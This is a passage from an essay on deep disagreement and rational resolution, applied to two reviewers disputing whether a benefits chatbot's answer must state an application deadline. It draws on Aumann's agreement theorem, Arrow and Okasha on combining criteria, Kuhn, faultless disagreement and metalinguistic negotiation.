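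This doesn't make the two methods equally good. A circular argument can support a true principle, and some philosophers hold that we are entitled to trust perception or induction without first proving it reliable. Lynch himself thinks there are practical reasons for choosing between principles. In his "method game", as Arroyo describes it, people choose methods for a parallel world without knowing their own place in it. A creationist might agree to prefer science there, but the philosopher Klemens Kappel objects that she could still say the Bible happens to be the best source in this world.

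Neither theory fits Paula and Frank's disagreement well. They trust the same sources about benefits and deadlines, so they do not disagree about principles for finding things out. Ranalli similarly objects that Lynch's theory has trouble with moral disagreements, and considers extending it to fundamental normative principles of every kind. But the extended theory would not fit well either, because Frank's view that an answer should include the deadline is hardly fundamental. He can defend it by pointing to what happens to people who miss the deadline, without assuming that answers should include deadlines.

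### Finding common ground while arguing

The earliest reply denies that people must start with enough common ground to settle their disagreement. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, argued that discussion often produces shared assumptions. People who disagree about abortion or quotas do argue, some of them at an exceptionally high level, and they agree on a great deal, though not enough to settle the matter now.

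Lugg considers retreating to neutral ground only one strategy among many. Each side can also bring out hidden strengths in its own view and hidden weaknesses in the other, and may discover faults in its own view while doing so. On quotas, he suggested that people might find arguments that don't depend on whether groups have rights, or negotiate a position both sides could accept for a time.

Arroyo mentions a real argument of this kind, Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), which grants for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person and defends abortion anyway. If Thomson is right, people could settle whether abortion is permissible without settling whether the fetus is a person. Mary Anne Warren replied two years later that every convincing argument on either side depends on whether the fetus is a person. Philosophers disagree about whether Thomson's approach works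 for abortion, but Fogelin can't rule it out just by showing that the question of personhood is intractable.

A detour is much easier to find in the chatbot case. Paula has never said that the deadline does any harm, so she might well accept a version of the answer with one more sentence. Frank would pass that version too. They would then agree on what to publish without agreeing on what the chatbot is for, although that question would come up again the next time the chatbot left something out.

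Lugg's reply has two weaknesses. First, Henderson reports the objection that several of Lugg's methods persuade people without giving them a reason. That seems fair for a negotiated truce, which settles a dispute without rationally resolving it, but not for showing someone a flaw in their own view. Second, Lugg shows only that agreement may come. In 1986 he thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the quota dispute would become resolvable, but it continues forty years later. Henderson adds that common ground can exist and still be useless, because people often can't identify their own deepest commitments, and that arguing to persuade may not be the best way to find them.

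### Suspending judgment

Richard Feldman replied to Fogelin in 2005 that deep disagreements have rational resolutions like any others. As Henderson explains it, Feldman is an evidentialist: he thinks people should believe whatever their evidence supports, and suspend judgment when it is balanced. So if Henry and Richard had no better reason for one framework than for the other, both should suspend judgment about the age of the Earth. Feldman grants that this leaves the issue open, but he counts the disagreement as resolved because they would no longer disagree.

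Henderson accepts much of this but thinks it misses what worried Fogelin. Two people might suspend judgment as soon as they learn that they disagree, before either has given an argument, so their agreement doesn't show what argument can do. The agreement also has no content, because if Paula and Frank both suspend judgment, they agree only that the missing deadline either should or should not be enough to fail the answer. Henderson calls an argument *productive* if it increases the relevant common ground, and calls it a *substantial resolution* when the parties come to agree on everything important to the issue. Fogelin was asking whether argument can produce a substantial resolution.

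Feldman would answer that the parties have still made progress, because each has learned that a view rested on a principle with little support. That may be worth knowing, but Lugg had already argued against retreating to neutral ground too readily. He held that people ought to consider everything they think relevant, and that someone who sets aside every contested belief may discard good information.

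### Is the other reviewer a peer?

The *equal-weight view*, a popular view about disagreement, gives people another reason to suspend judgment. According to this view, people should give an *epistemic peer's* opinion as much weight as their own. Suppose Johnny and Maria add up a restaurant bill, and he gets $20 and she gets $22. If they are equally good at arithmetic and have looked at the same bill, they are epistemic peers. If Johnny is 80% sure that the total is $20 and Maria thinks the chance is only 20%, both should move to about 50% and add it up again.

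Matheson (2021), in *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution*, shows that this view makes deep disagreements between peers rationally resolvable too, and defends the view against critics who find that consequence untenable. The result covers only peers, so Paula would first have to decide whether Frank judges chatbot answers as well as she does. She could count how many of his past verdicts were right, but she would be using her own standard, by which he has failed many good answers. Frank would find that Paula has passed many bad ones. These assessments are circular in much the same way as Henry's defence of the Bible. Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, also notes that someone in a deep disagreement need not regard the other person as a peer.

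It helps to consider each question separately. Paula and Frank are probably peers about how many readers would miss the deadline, so each should take the other's estimate seriously. (Robert Aumann's agreement theorem gives a stronger result for such factual questions, assuming both people start from the same probabilities.) But when they judge whether a missing deadline should count against the answer, neither has a track record that both could check.

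Paula and Frank could still average their scores. In the earlier example, Paula's weights gave the answer an 8 and Frank's gave it a 7. The average is 7.5, which is exactly their shared threshold, so the answer passes. But neither of them has learned anything about deadlines, and the result is arbitrary, as it would have been if the threshold were 7.6 and the answer had failed.

### Agreeing on how to argue

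Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, holds that people can argue productively without sharing any beliefs or values about the topic. They need some language in common, and they need to share certain commitments and skills:

- They are willing to defend a belief when the other side challenges it.
- They respond rationally to evidence.
- They let each other speak, and they are sincere and clear.
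- They can find the point on which they really differ.

Phillips thinks that Fogelin's examples misled him. People deciding what order to buy groceries in hardly disagree, so it isn't surprising that they settle the matter by pointing to what they both know. A better comparison for abortion would be a serious dispute that people had managed to resolve. Two sports fans can also keep arguing after one of them doubts a record book. The doubter might have found errors in other books from the same publisher, or have attended every game of the season, and the two can then discuss which evidence is stronger.

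Phillips extends this to values with an example in which contractors find a pack of wild dogs on their building site. One wants a hunter to shoot the dogs at once for safety, and another wants to wait for animal control because animal lives matter too. These values rest partly on beliefs that evidence can bear on, such as how much danger the contractors are in. Changing someone's mind may also take a while, which Phillips compares to wiggling a loose tooth for weeks before it comes out.

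The difficulty is that Henry and Richard could both promise to "respond rationally to evidence" and then disagree about whether a fossil is evidence of anything. The commitment sounds purely procedural, but it includes a good part of the standard. If the contractors agree about the danger but one of them cares less about dogs, it isn't obvious what evidence would bring them to agree. Phillips concedes that argument gets harder as people share fewer beliefs, because the commitments become harder to keep, and that people may run out of time. Two doctors with clashing views on medical ethics may need hours to work through their differences but have only minutes to decide about a patient. In practice, this concession is fairly close to the milder reading of Fogelin.

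Phillips takes several of these conditions from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam. The theory describes an ideal discussion in four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish that they disagree. In the opening stage, they decide to try to resolve the disagreement and agree on rules and on which propositions they may use as premises. They argue in the argumentation stage, and in the concluding stage they decide whether the disagreement is resolved and in whose favour. Neither party may later deny a starting point that both accepted, and a party whose defence fails must withdraw the claim.

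Reviewers usually skip the opening stage. Paula and Frank could use it to write down that the eligibility rules in the answer are correct, that the deadline is missing, and that the ministry decides what the chatbot is for. Once they had agreed on that last point, Frank could win the argument by producing a ministry document. The opening stage can't create common ground where there is none. If the two of them can't agree on a single useful premise, they have the problem Fogelin warned about, but they have found it before starting the argument.

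*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol for overseeing AI systems that has a similar opening. It is meant to improve on *Debate*, in which two "consultants" defend different answers to a question and cannot switch, so they always end in disagreement. In the new protocol, the consultants share the aim of finding the correct answer. At each turn they identify a crux (a specific point at issue between them), update their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other one. The protocol assumes that one answer is correct and the other wrong, so Paula and Frank would first have to agree on what makes a verdict correct.

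### Looking for a method both accept

Melchior proposes to stop asking what makes disagreements deep and to study the irresolvable ones directly. He argues that hinges and fundamental principles are unclear notions, and critics have pointed out that the standard creationist example does not involve a fundamental principle. His simpler definition is that a disagreement is *rationally irresolvable* if there is no available method that both parties believe is a proper way to find out who is right. He assumes that both are honest and follow their own rules of reasoning, which excludes people who are merely stubborn.

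Melchior tests the idea by changing the creationist example slightly. Suppose the creationist accepts that one geological method can overrule the Bible, or both sides trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. They apply the method or ask the leader, and the disagreement ends. He thinks most people would then say it was never deep.

This also explains why Feldman and Fogelin seem to be addressing different questions. Feldman is right that the dispute about the Earth has an objectively rational resolution, which is to accept what the scientific evidence supports. But the creationist has no reason, by his own standards, to accept that resolution, so Fogelin is right that argument won't lead these two people to it.

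In this definition, Melchior holds fixed what each party believes about good reasoning. He says that a disagreement still counts as irresolvable if one party could come to share the other's standards by living in the other's culture. But Lugg argued that discussion can change such beliefs, so a disagreement that is irresolvable by Melchior's definition today might end next year, after one party has changed standards. The definition Melchior uses here also allows the shared method to be a bad one. Two people can resolve a disagreement with a crystal ball if both believe in it, and two reviewers who both defer to an AI judge could resolve theirs even if the judge is bad.

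Still, a team can use the definition by asking whether there is a method that Paula and Frank would both accept for deciding if a missing deadline should fail an answer. They might accept a ruling from the ministry, or a trial in which twenty applicants use the chatbot and someone counts how many apply in time. They have to agree on the method before they see the result, because people easily find fault with a method that has just gone against them.

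### How many disputes over AI output are this deep?

Probably few disagreements about AI output involve standards so different that reasoning fails, though no one seems to have counted them. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of how to reduce uncertainty in group judgments, notes that raters disagree for many reasons, from inconsistent readings of the criteria to differences in background that give them different perspectives. People who have read the criteria differently can compare their readings, which is clearly a normal exchange of reasons. Only the differences in perspective could plausibly leave people with too little in common to reason together, and most of those will still leave them with a good deal in common.

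Paula and Frank share a language, nearly all the facts and at least a broad purpose, and each can give reasons that the other understands. Their dispute looks much more like the one about the drive home from the shops than the one about abortion. The psychiatrists' disagreement is harder to classify because, although the three share a profession and presumably its evidence, nobody has asked them whether they would all accept any one method.

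A dispute over AI output is more likely to be deep when the output is about something people already deeply disagree on. If Henry and Richard rate a chatbot's statement that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, Henry will mark it as an error. No rubric for accuracy will help, because they disagree about what is accurate. The same goes for an answer about the morality of abortion. Differences in preference can also be deep when the topic itself is not divisive. One rater may think a chatbot should give an adult frank information about a dangerous hobby because adults run their own lives, while another thinks it should discourage anything that might get someone killed. They might agree on every risk and still rank freedom and safety differently. They could probably still agree about many particular answers, such as one that gets the safety equipment wrong.

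Feldman's resolution doesn't help a team with a product to release much, even when it is rational. Philosophers can leave a question open, but the agency has to either show the public this answer or withhold it. If Paula and Frank suspend judgment while the chatbot is online, citizens will keep reading the answer without the deadline, as Paula wants. If the chatbot is still waiting for approval, citizens won't see the answer, and Frank gets his way.

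## What sharing information can and cannot settle

Before the agency decides, it can at least make sure that Paula and Frank know the same things. Paula may have seen the ministry's figures on late applications, and Frank may have watched people use the chatbot. If they told each other everything they knew, some of their disagreement would presumably go away. According to a mathematical result, ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and share everything they know should end up agreeing on all questions of fact.

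### Aumann's theorem

A person who reasons with probabilities starts with a *prior*, the probabilities they assign before learning anything in particular, and updates it with their own information to reach a *posterior*. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

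To see why the theorem holds, suppose it is common knowledge that Paula puts the chance that most readers would miss the deadline at 30% and Frank puts it at 60%. Their common knowledge leaves a set of situations open, and Paula knows from her private information which group of these situations she is in. She would arrive at 30% in every group, since otherwise her 30% would not be common knowledge. If the chance is 30% in each group, it is 30% across the whole set. Frank's information divides the same set into different groups, and by the same reasoning the chance across the set is 60%. Both figures are the probability of one event in one set of situations, calculated from one prior, so they can't differ.

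The argument requires that both people have a common prior, that their posteriors are common knowledge, and that they are estimating the probability of the same event. They do not need to have the same evidence, or even to know what kind of evidence the other has.

### Agreeing by exchanging estimates

Aumann's theorem describes where people end up, but not how they get there. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe a conversation that leads to agreement. One person states a probability, the other updates on it and replies, and they continue in turn. *Rational dialogues* (2023), a later paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, summarises the 1982 result that such a dialogue always reaches a point after which neither person changes their mind, and by then they agree.

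Suppose the agency has six stored answers, and both reviewers know that numbers 3 and 4 contain an outdated rule. Someone picks an answer at random. Paula learns only whether it is among the first three or the last three, and Frank learns only whether it is among the first four or the last two. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. The answer picked is number 1.

1. Paula knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so she puts the chance of an outdated rule at 1/3.
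2. Frank learns nothing from this, because Paula would have said the same about the last three. He knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.
3. Paula says 1/3 again.
4. Frank can now rule out number 4. If it had been number 4, his 1/2 would have told Paula so, and she would have been certain that the rule was outdated. He moves to 1/3.

They end on Paula's figure. If they had simply given each other's opinions equal weight, they would have ended halfway between their two figures. Paula also changed Frank's mind by repeating her figure. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures, and so look hopelessly stuck to an observer, until they suddenly agree at the last step.

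Agreement of this kind can also leave useful information unshared. Suppose the rules for a benefit recently changed. Paula knows which version is in force but not which one the chatbot used, and Frank knows which one it used but not which is in force. If each thinks the two versions are equally likely for the part they don't know, both put the chance that the answer is correct at 50%. They already agree, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. If they shared what they knew, they would immediately know whether the answer was correct. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model, because an exact probability usually reveals the information behind it. Reviewers who tell each other only "pass" or "fail" reveal much less, so they have more reason to explain their judgments.

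Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that the number of messages needed to reach agreement doesn't explain why honest people keep disagreeing, although he had expected it to. He found that 1/(δε²) messages are always enough to bring two people's estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, and at most 1,000 to get within 10 points with a probability of 90%. The limit is the same however much each of them knows.

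The proof tracks the average square of their estimates over all possible situations. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so this average can't exceed 1. While the two people are too far apart, each message raises the average by more than δε², so they must get close enough within 1/(δε²) messages.

These ideal reasoners are very unlike real people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice is about to tell him her own estimate, 90%. Alice should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%. Aaronson also gives a method for people with limited computing power to imitate such a conversation, but it takes so many steps that he calls it impractical.

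Two people can agree on an estimate that is wrong. If both ignored their evidence and said 50%, they would agree before exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate people agree on is approximately correct.

### Do people start from the same prior?

Most criticism of the theorem has focused on the common prior. The argument for a common prior is that if Paula and Frank have different starting points, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling or their friends. If those influences count as information, then Paula and Frank had the same prior before they received it. Aaronson takes this argument seriously but rejects it. He writes that Sunday school teachers are partly giving five-year-olds a prior over possible religions, not just information for updating a shared one. He suggests that people's different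 priors are a large part of what makes them different people.

Different priors matter less for some questions than for others. If Paula and Frank start with different guesses about how many readers would miss the deadline, a trial with a few hundred readers should bring their estimates close together, unless one of them began nearly certain. But Henry and Richard's priors about the age of the Earth are so far apart that the same fossils will hardly change Henry's mind.

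Aaronson lists other reasons the theorem might not apply to people, including that they "weigh the same evidence by different criteria". He thinks a common prior would remove several of these reasons, because it would include shared probabilities for every way of weighing evidence or reading an ambiguous sentence. That works if Paula and Frank are both trying to find out whether some claim is true, but not if they agree on all the facts about the answer and want different things from it.

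### The same facts and different verdicts

Suppose Paula and Frank are about to review a chatbot's answer that neither has read. Paula accepts any accurate answer, while Frank accepts only answers that are both accurate and complete. From experience with the chatbot, they agree on how likely the answer is to be accurate, complete, both, or neither.

| The answer is | Probability | Paula | Frank |
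|---|---|---|---|
| accurate and complete | 0.5 | accepts | accepts |
| accurate but incomplete | 0.3 | accepts | rejects |
| inaccurate | 0.2 | rejects | rejects |

Paula puts the chance that the answer is acceptable at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and Frank puts it at 0.5. Sharing these figures won't change either estimate. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because Paula is estimating the probability that the answer is accurate, and Frank the probability that it is both accurate and complete. They agree on the probability of each event. There is a 30% chance that they will still disagree about whether the answer is acceptable after they read it and no uncertainty remains.

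A manager who saw only the 0.8 and the 0.5 might conclude that Paula has too high an opinion of the chatbot and send her more test results. More information can even widen the gap between their estimates. If both had first believed that 70% of answers were accurate and complete and another 10% were accurate but incomplete, they would have said 0.8 and 0.7. After seeing the true figures, they say 0.8 and 0.5.

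People can also disagree when their figures are identical. If 15% of the answers are acceptable only to Paula and another 15% only to Frank, they will give the same probability that the next answer is acceptable but disagree about 30% of the answers they read.

Sharing facts removes disagreement about facts, but leaves disagreement about every case that the two standards classify differently. (Facts may also give someone a reason to change their standard, but then that reason causes the change, not just the sharing.) How many cases are left depends on the chatbot as well as the reviewers. If its developers made it add the deadline to every accurate answer, and those answers lacked nothing else, the middle row would be empty.

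One possible way around this is to apply the theorem directly to verdicts. Economists have extended it from probabilities to decisions, and passing or failing an answer is a decision. Under the extended theorem, if like-minded people have common knowledge of each other's decisions, those decisions are the same. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, credit the idea to Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach, who arrived at it independently.

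Tarbush explains in *Agreeing on decisions* (2013) that Bacharach's version needs two conditions. The first is the *sure-thing principle*. If Frank would fail an answer after learning that the deadline was in March, and would also fail it after learning that it was in June, then he should fail it when he knows only that it was in one of those months. The second is that the people are *like-minded*, meaning they would make the same decision if they had the same information.

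Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum found a flaw in Bacharach's setup. His conditions required a rule for what Paula would do with information she could not have in his model. Tarbush repairs it by adding situations in which people imagine themselves knowing less than they do, and Aumann and Hart give another corrected version. But both repairs still require like-mindedness, a condition Paula and Frank do not meet. Given the same complete information about an answer that has no deadline, she passes it and he fails it. When applied to verdicts, the theorem assumes something very close to a shared standard, so it can't show that talking will produce one.

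### The same criteria with different weights

The reviewers' standards are often closer than that. Suppose Paula and Frank have to choose one of two answers for the portal. They both judge answers by accuracy and completeness, and they agree on the scores out of 10.

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 9 | 4 |
| Answer Y | 7 | 8 |

Let *w* be the weight on accuracy and 1 − *w* the weight on completeness. Then X scores 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*, and Y scores 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − *w*. X scores higher if 4 + 5*w* > 8 − *w*, so 6*w* > 4, or *w* > 2/3.

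With equal weights, Frank prefers Y by 7.5 to 6.5. Paula gives accuracy double weight, or two thirds of the total, so X and Y tie at about 7.33. She would prefer X only if she gave accuracy even more weight.

The two reviewers therefore only need to agree on whether accuracy should get more or less than two thirds of the weight, not on an exact figure. Reviewers who give it 50% and 65% both choose Y, and reviewers who give it 70% and 95% both choose X. Reviewers at 65% and 70% choose differently even though their standards are almost the same. It may help the two reviewers to discuss the question without percentages. X is two points more accurate and Y is four points more complete, so X is better only if a point of accuracy is worth more than two points of completeness.

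If one answer leads on accuracy and the other on completeness, the more accurate one wins when accuracy's share of the weight is greater than the completeness lead divided by the sum of the two leads. With leads of 2 on accuracy and 4 on completeness, that threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or about 67%. An answer that is better on both criteria wins whatever the weights. A team whose members all give accuracy between 50% and 60% of the weight can agree on every pair without a threshold in that range, and argue about weights only for the rest.

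Information can still help here, because it can move the line without either reviewer changing their weights. If a check of the sources showed that Y deserved a 9 for accuracy, the answers would be equally accurate, and Y would win as long as completeness had any weight. If Frank pointed out a second omission and X's completeness fell to 3, the line would rise to 5/7, or about 71%, and a reviewer at 70% would switch from X to Y.

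### Scientists weigh the same criteria differently too

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that people who share criteria can work out the right weights for them, even in science. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) names five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings. He thought that scientists share these criteria and that they matter a great deal, but that two scientists could apply them to the same theories and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

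The criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain roughly how the planets move. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which is what astronomers actually did, took no less work.

The criteria also conflict. Consistency with the rest of physics favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps relied on a stationary Earth. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favour one theory in some respects and its rival in others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide where accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn says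 they could and did disagree about this without violating any of the criteria.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to mob psychology. A teaching note for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011) makes a more careful complaint, that Kuhn calls the criteria "values" and never asks why scientists are right to use them. An inconsistent theory can't be true, so people who want true theories have a reason to demand consistency. Without such reasons, the note argues, everything Kuhn says would apply equally well to a cult with stable values and a lively literature. That seems right about consistency and accuracy. But the note concedes that simplicity is harder to justify, and showing that two criteria both lead towards truth doesn't show how to trade one against the other.

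Kuhn's examples also suggest how such disputes can end. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A theory comes out ahead under a wider range of weights when it becomes more accurate, just as Y does when its accuracy score rises. Astronomers didn't have to agree on how much simplicity was worth. But Kuhn points out that Kepler would never have made his improvements if nobody had first chosen the new system for other reasons.

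### Is there any acceptable way to combine the criteria?

Kuhn's view is usually summarized as there being "no algorithm" for choosing between theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this could mean two opposite things. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable rules for combining the criteria and no neutral way to pick one. But there might also be no acceptable rule at all.

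Okasha gets the second possibility from a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how to turn the rankings of individual voters into one ranking for society. Okasha treats each criterion as if it were a voter. Accuracy ranks the theories from most to least accurate, simplicity ranks them from simplest to least simple, and a rule has to combine these rankings into an overall one. Applied to chatbot answers, Arrow's four conditions are:

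- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the answers.
- *Weak Pareto*: if one answer is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether X ranks above Y depends only on how the criteria rank X and Y, and not on where some third answer comes.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion always gets its way, whatever the others say.

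Each of these looks reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four when there are three or more options. (With only two, many rules can. Majority voting by the criteria is one of them, but with three answers it can go round in a circle.)

A team could give up the last condition and let accuracy decide the ranking, using completeness only to break ties. Okasha objects to the scientific version of this rule, in which fit with the data always comes first, because real data contain errors, so the theory that fits them best is often not the best theory. For chatbot answers, the rule would rank a slightly more accurate answer first even if it left out nearly everything. There is a better case for dropping the first condition, since a team doesn't need a rule for combinations of rankings that could never occur. Okasha accepts this reasoning where two criteria always trade off against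 each other, but doubts that they usually do, or that dropping the condition would reliably help.

He finds a better solution in the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it can take into account that X is more accurate than Y and that Y is more complete than X, but not by how much. Suppose the agency replaced its completeness scale with a more generous one, on which X gets 6.5 instead of 4 and Y still gets 8. Y still ranks higher on completeness, but a reviewer who weights the criteria equally now prefers X, by 7.75 to 7.5. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, neither the old result nor the new one is better founded.

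Sen showed that the impossibility disappears if scores can be compared across voters, or in Okasha's case across criteria. This requires comparing Y's lead on completeness with X's lead on accuracy, not just judging each lead on its own scale. The calculation with two thirds did this when it treated a point on one scale as comparable with a point on the other. Such comparisons can sound odd, and Okasha doubts that anyone could even measure differences in fruitfulness. But he thinks they are possible in some cases, especially in statistics, where simplicity and fit with the data can both be given meaningful numbers.

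A weaker kind of comparison is sometimes enough. If each criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores, people can compare scores by percentage, for example that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate. They can then multiply the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, X gets 9 × 4 = 36 and Y gets 7 × 8 = 56, and doubling every score for completeness would not change the order.

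But multiplying also changes when X wins. With the weights as exponents, accuracy needs more than about 73% of the weight for X to win, compared with 67% when the scores are added. A reviewer who gives accuracy 70% would therefore choose X by adding and Y by multiplying, and both methods satisfy Arrow's other conditions once the right comparisons are available. Okasha likewise concludes that comparable scores let people escape Arrow's problem but usually return them to Kuhn's, with many acceptable rules and no obvious way to choose between them. He leaves open whether further requirements could narrow the rules down to one.

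Teams that review AI output often use grades such as "good", "adequate" and "poor". *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) explores grading scientific theories on each criterion, instead of ranking them, as another way to avoid Arrow's result. Grades don't require reviewers to distinguish a 6.5 from a 7, but they still need to mean the same thing on each criterion and to each reviewer. If Paula calls an answer without a deadline "adequate" for completeness and Frank calls it "poor", agreeing on the weights won't be enough to make them agree on how good the answer is.

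## Giving reasons for one standard over another

Suppose Paula and Frank now agree on every fact about the answer and know exactly how their standards differ. Only Frank's requires the answer to include the deadline. It isn't obvious that either can give the other a reason to change standards. If a standard is like a taste in food, they could both be right, and there would be nothing to argue about.

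### Disagreements in which nobody is mistaken

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Kölbel calls a disagreement *faultless* if one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso was better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them enough. Kölbel holds that each may have the view she ought to have. He doesn't think every dispute about taste is like this, since a person who has forgotten what a film star looked like can misjudge how pretty she was.

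A short proof seems to rule out faultless disagreement. If Matisse was better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Kölbel avoids this conclusion by making truth relative to a *perspective*. "Matisse was better" can be true in Olivia's perspective and untrue in Felicity's, and people make a mistake only when they believe something that isn't true in their own. He compares this to tense, since "It is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. The philosopher John MacFarlane developed a related view, in which the truth of such a claim depends on the situation of whoever is assessing it. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realists about beauty can account for these cases without such theories.

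If Olivia and Felicity were only reporting their preferences, they wouldn't be contradicting each other, any more than two people who like different ice creams are. Kölbel adds that people can look back and decide that they were wrong to think Matisse better, though they did prefer him at the time. They couldn't think this if believing that Matisse is better were the same as believing that they prefer him.

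Relativism has a similar problem. Felicity can accept that "Matisse was better" is true in Olivia's perspective, and Olivia can accept that it is untrue in Felicity's, so it is unclear what they still disagree about. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* objects that faultless disagreements, unlike ordinary ones, never give either person a reason to revise a belief. Kölbel himself says that people usually think it worth arguing because they assume one of them must be wrong. He therefore wants to allow faultless disagreement about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious, but not about how many chairs are in a room.

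Paula and Frank's disagreement about the deadline doesn't seem much like a disagreement about ice cream. Kölbel lets people differ about sardines because anyone who finds them tasty should normally be inclined to eat them, and whether that inclination is appropriate depends on the person's own constitution. Neither Paula nor Frank is applying for the benefit, so their constitutions have no bearing on whether a stranger needs to know the deadline. The agency also has to choose one answer for everybody, whereas Olivia and Felicity can hang different posters on their walls. Even if relativism is right about taste, it gives Paula and Frank little reason to stop arguing.

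### Arguing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can disagree even when their literal statements are compatible. For example, Oscar and Callie are making chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't, although they agree on what it tastes like. They use different thresholds for "spicy", so both statements are true. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy. By calling the chili spicy, Oscar is pressing for a threshold that would stop Callie from adding more.

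Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways and disagree about how they ought to use it. They needn't discuss the word itself or realise what they are doing. On sports radio, callers disagreed about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They presumably all knew what the horse had won, but some applied "athlete" to animals and others didn't. People who argue about whether a language model "reasons" may be doing something similar.

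The United Nations definition of torture covers severe physical or mental suffering that someone inflicts to punish a person or get information. The US Justice Department once used a narrower definition, which required pain as severe as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. If one person uses the first definition and says waterboarding is torture, and another uses the second and says it isn't, both can be right. They still disagree about which definition people should use when deciding how to treat prisoners.

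A metalinguistic negotiation differs from a merely verbal dispute because something depends on which meaning a word is given. In William James's story, people stop arguing once they distinguish the two senses of going round a squirrel, because nothing depends on which sense gets the phrase. Lawyers who distinguish torture₁ from torture₂ still have to decide which one the law should forbid. The word "pass" on the agency's form is like "torture" because the agency publishes whatever passes, which is why Paula and Frank's dispute survived Chalmers's test.

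Marques criticizes this account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. They might not be necessary because Paula and Frank would still disagree about which button to press if the form had a green button and a red one instead of words. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are metalinguistic but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards by having people choose the best use of a word based on the social role it already has. The role of "pass" explains why Paula and Frank care about the word, but not which answers deserve it.

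Plunkett and Sundell also recognise that basic terms, perhaps including "good", are the hardest cases for their account. Paula and Frank may mean the same thing by "good" and disagree about what is good. Whether or not they do, they disagree about which answers the agency should publish, and they can give reasons for and against a criterion.

### Four kinds of reason for a criterion

Frank wants the standard to require the deadline in every answer about who qualifies for a benefit. He can argue for this in at least four ways, and they don't all need the same common ground.

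He can appeal to the purpose of the output. David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that every work of art has a purpose, and that people should judge it by how well it achieves that purpose. A speech, for example, should persuade, and a history should instruct. If the chatbot exists to get eligible people their benefit, an answer that lets them miss the deadline serves that purpose less well. This argument works only if Paula accepts that purpose, or at least accepts that the ministry decides it. She must also believe that stating the deadline would help, which she might doubt if the application form displays it prominently. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the deadline should count for something, and Paula could agree while giving it very little weight.

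Frank can also point to the consequences of using the criterion, which extend beyond one answer because developers will change the chatbot to meet whatever standard the reviewers apply. Suppose the agency runs a trial with two groups of 1,000 eligible people. In one group, the chatbot's answers omit the deadline, and 100 people apply late because they didn't know about it. In the other, the chatbot always gives a deadline, and only 10 people are late for that reason. But the deadline it gives is sometimes outdated, and another 30 people are late because they trusted it. The criterion cuts the number of late applicants from 100 to 40.

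That is a good reason for Paula to adopt the criterion if she trusts the trial and cares how many people lose their money. She might instead propose that the answer mention a deadline and link to the official page, where the date is always current. They could test that version as well, and it might be better than what either first wanted. They can settle the matter this way only if they care about the same outcomes and accept the same kind of evidence.

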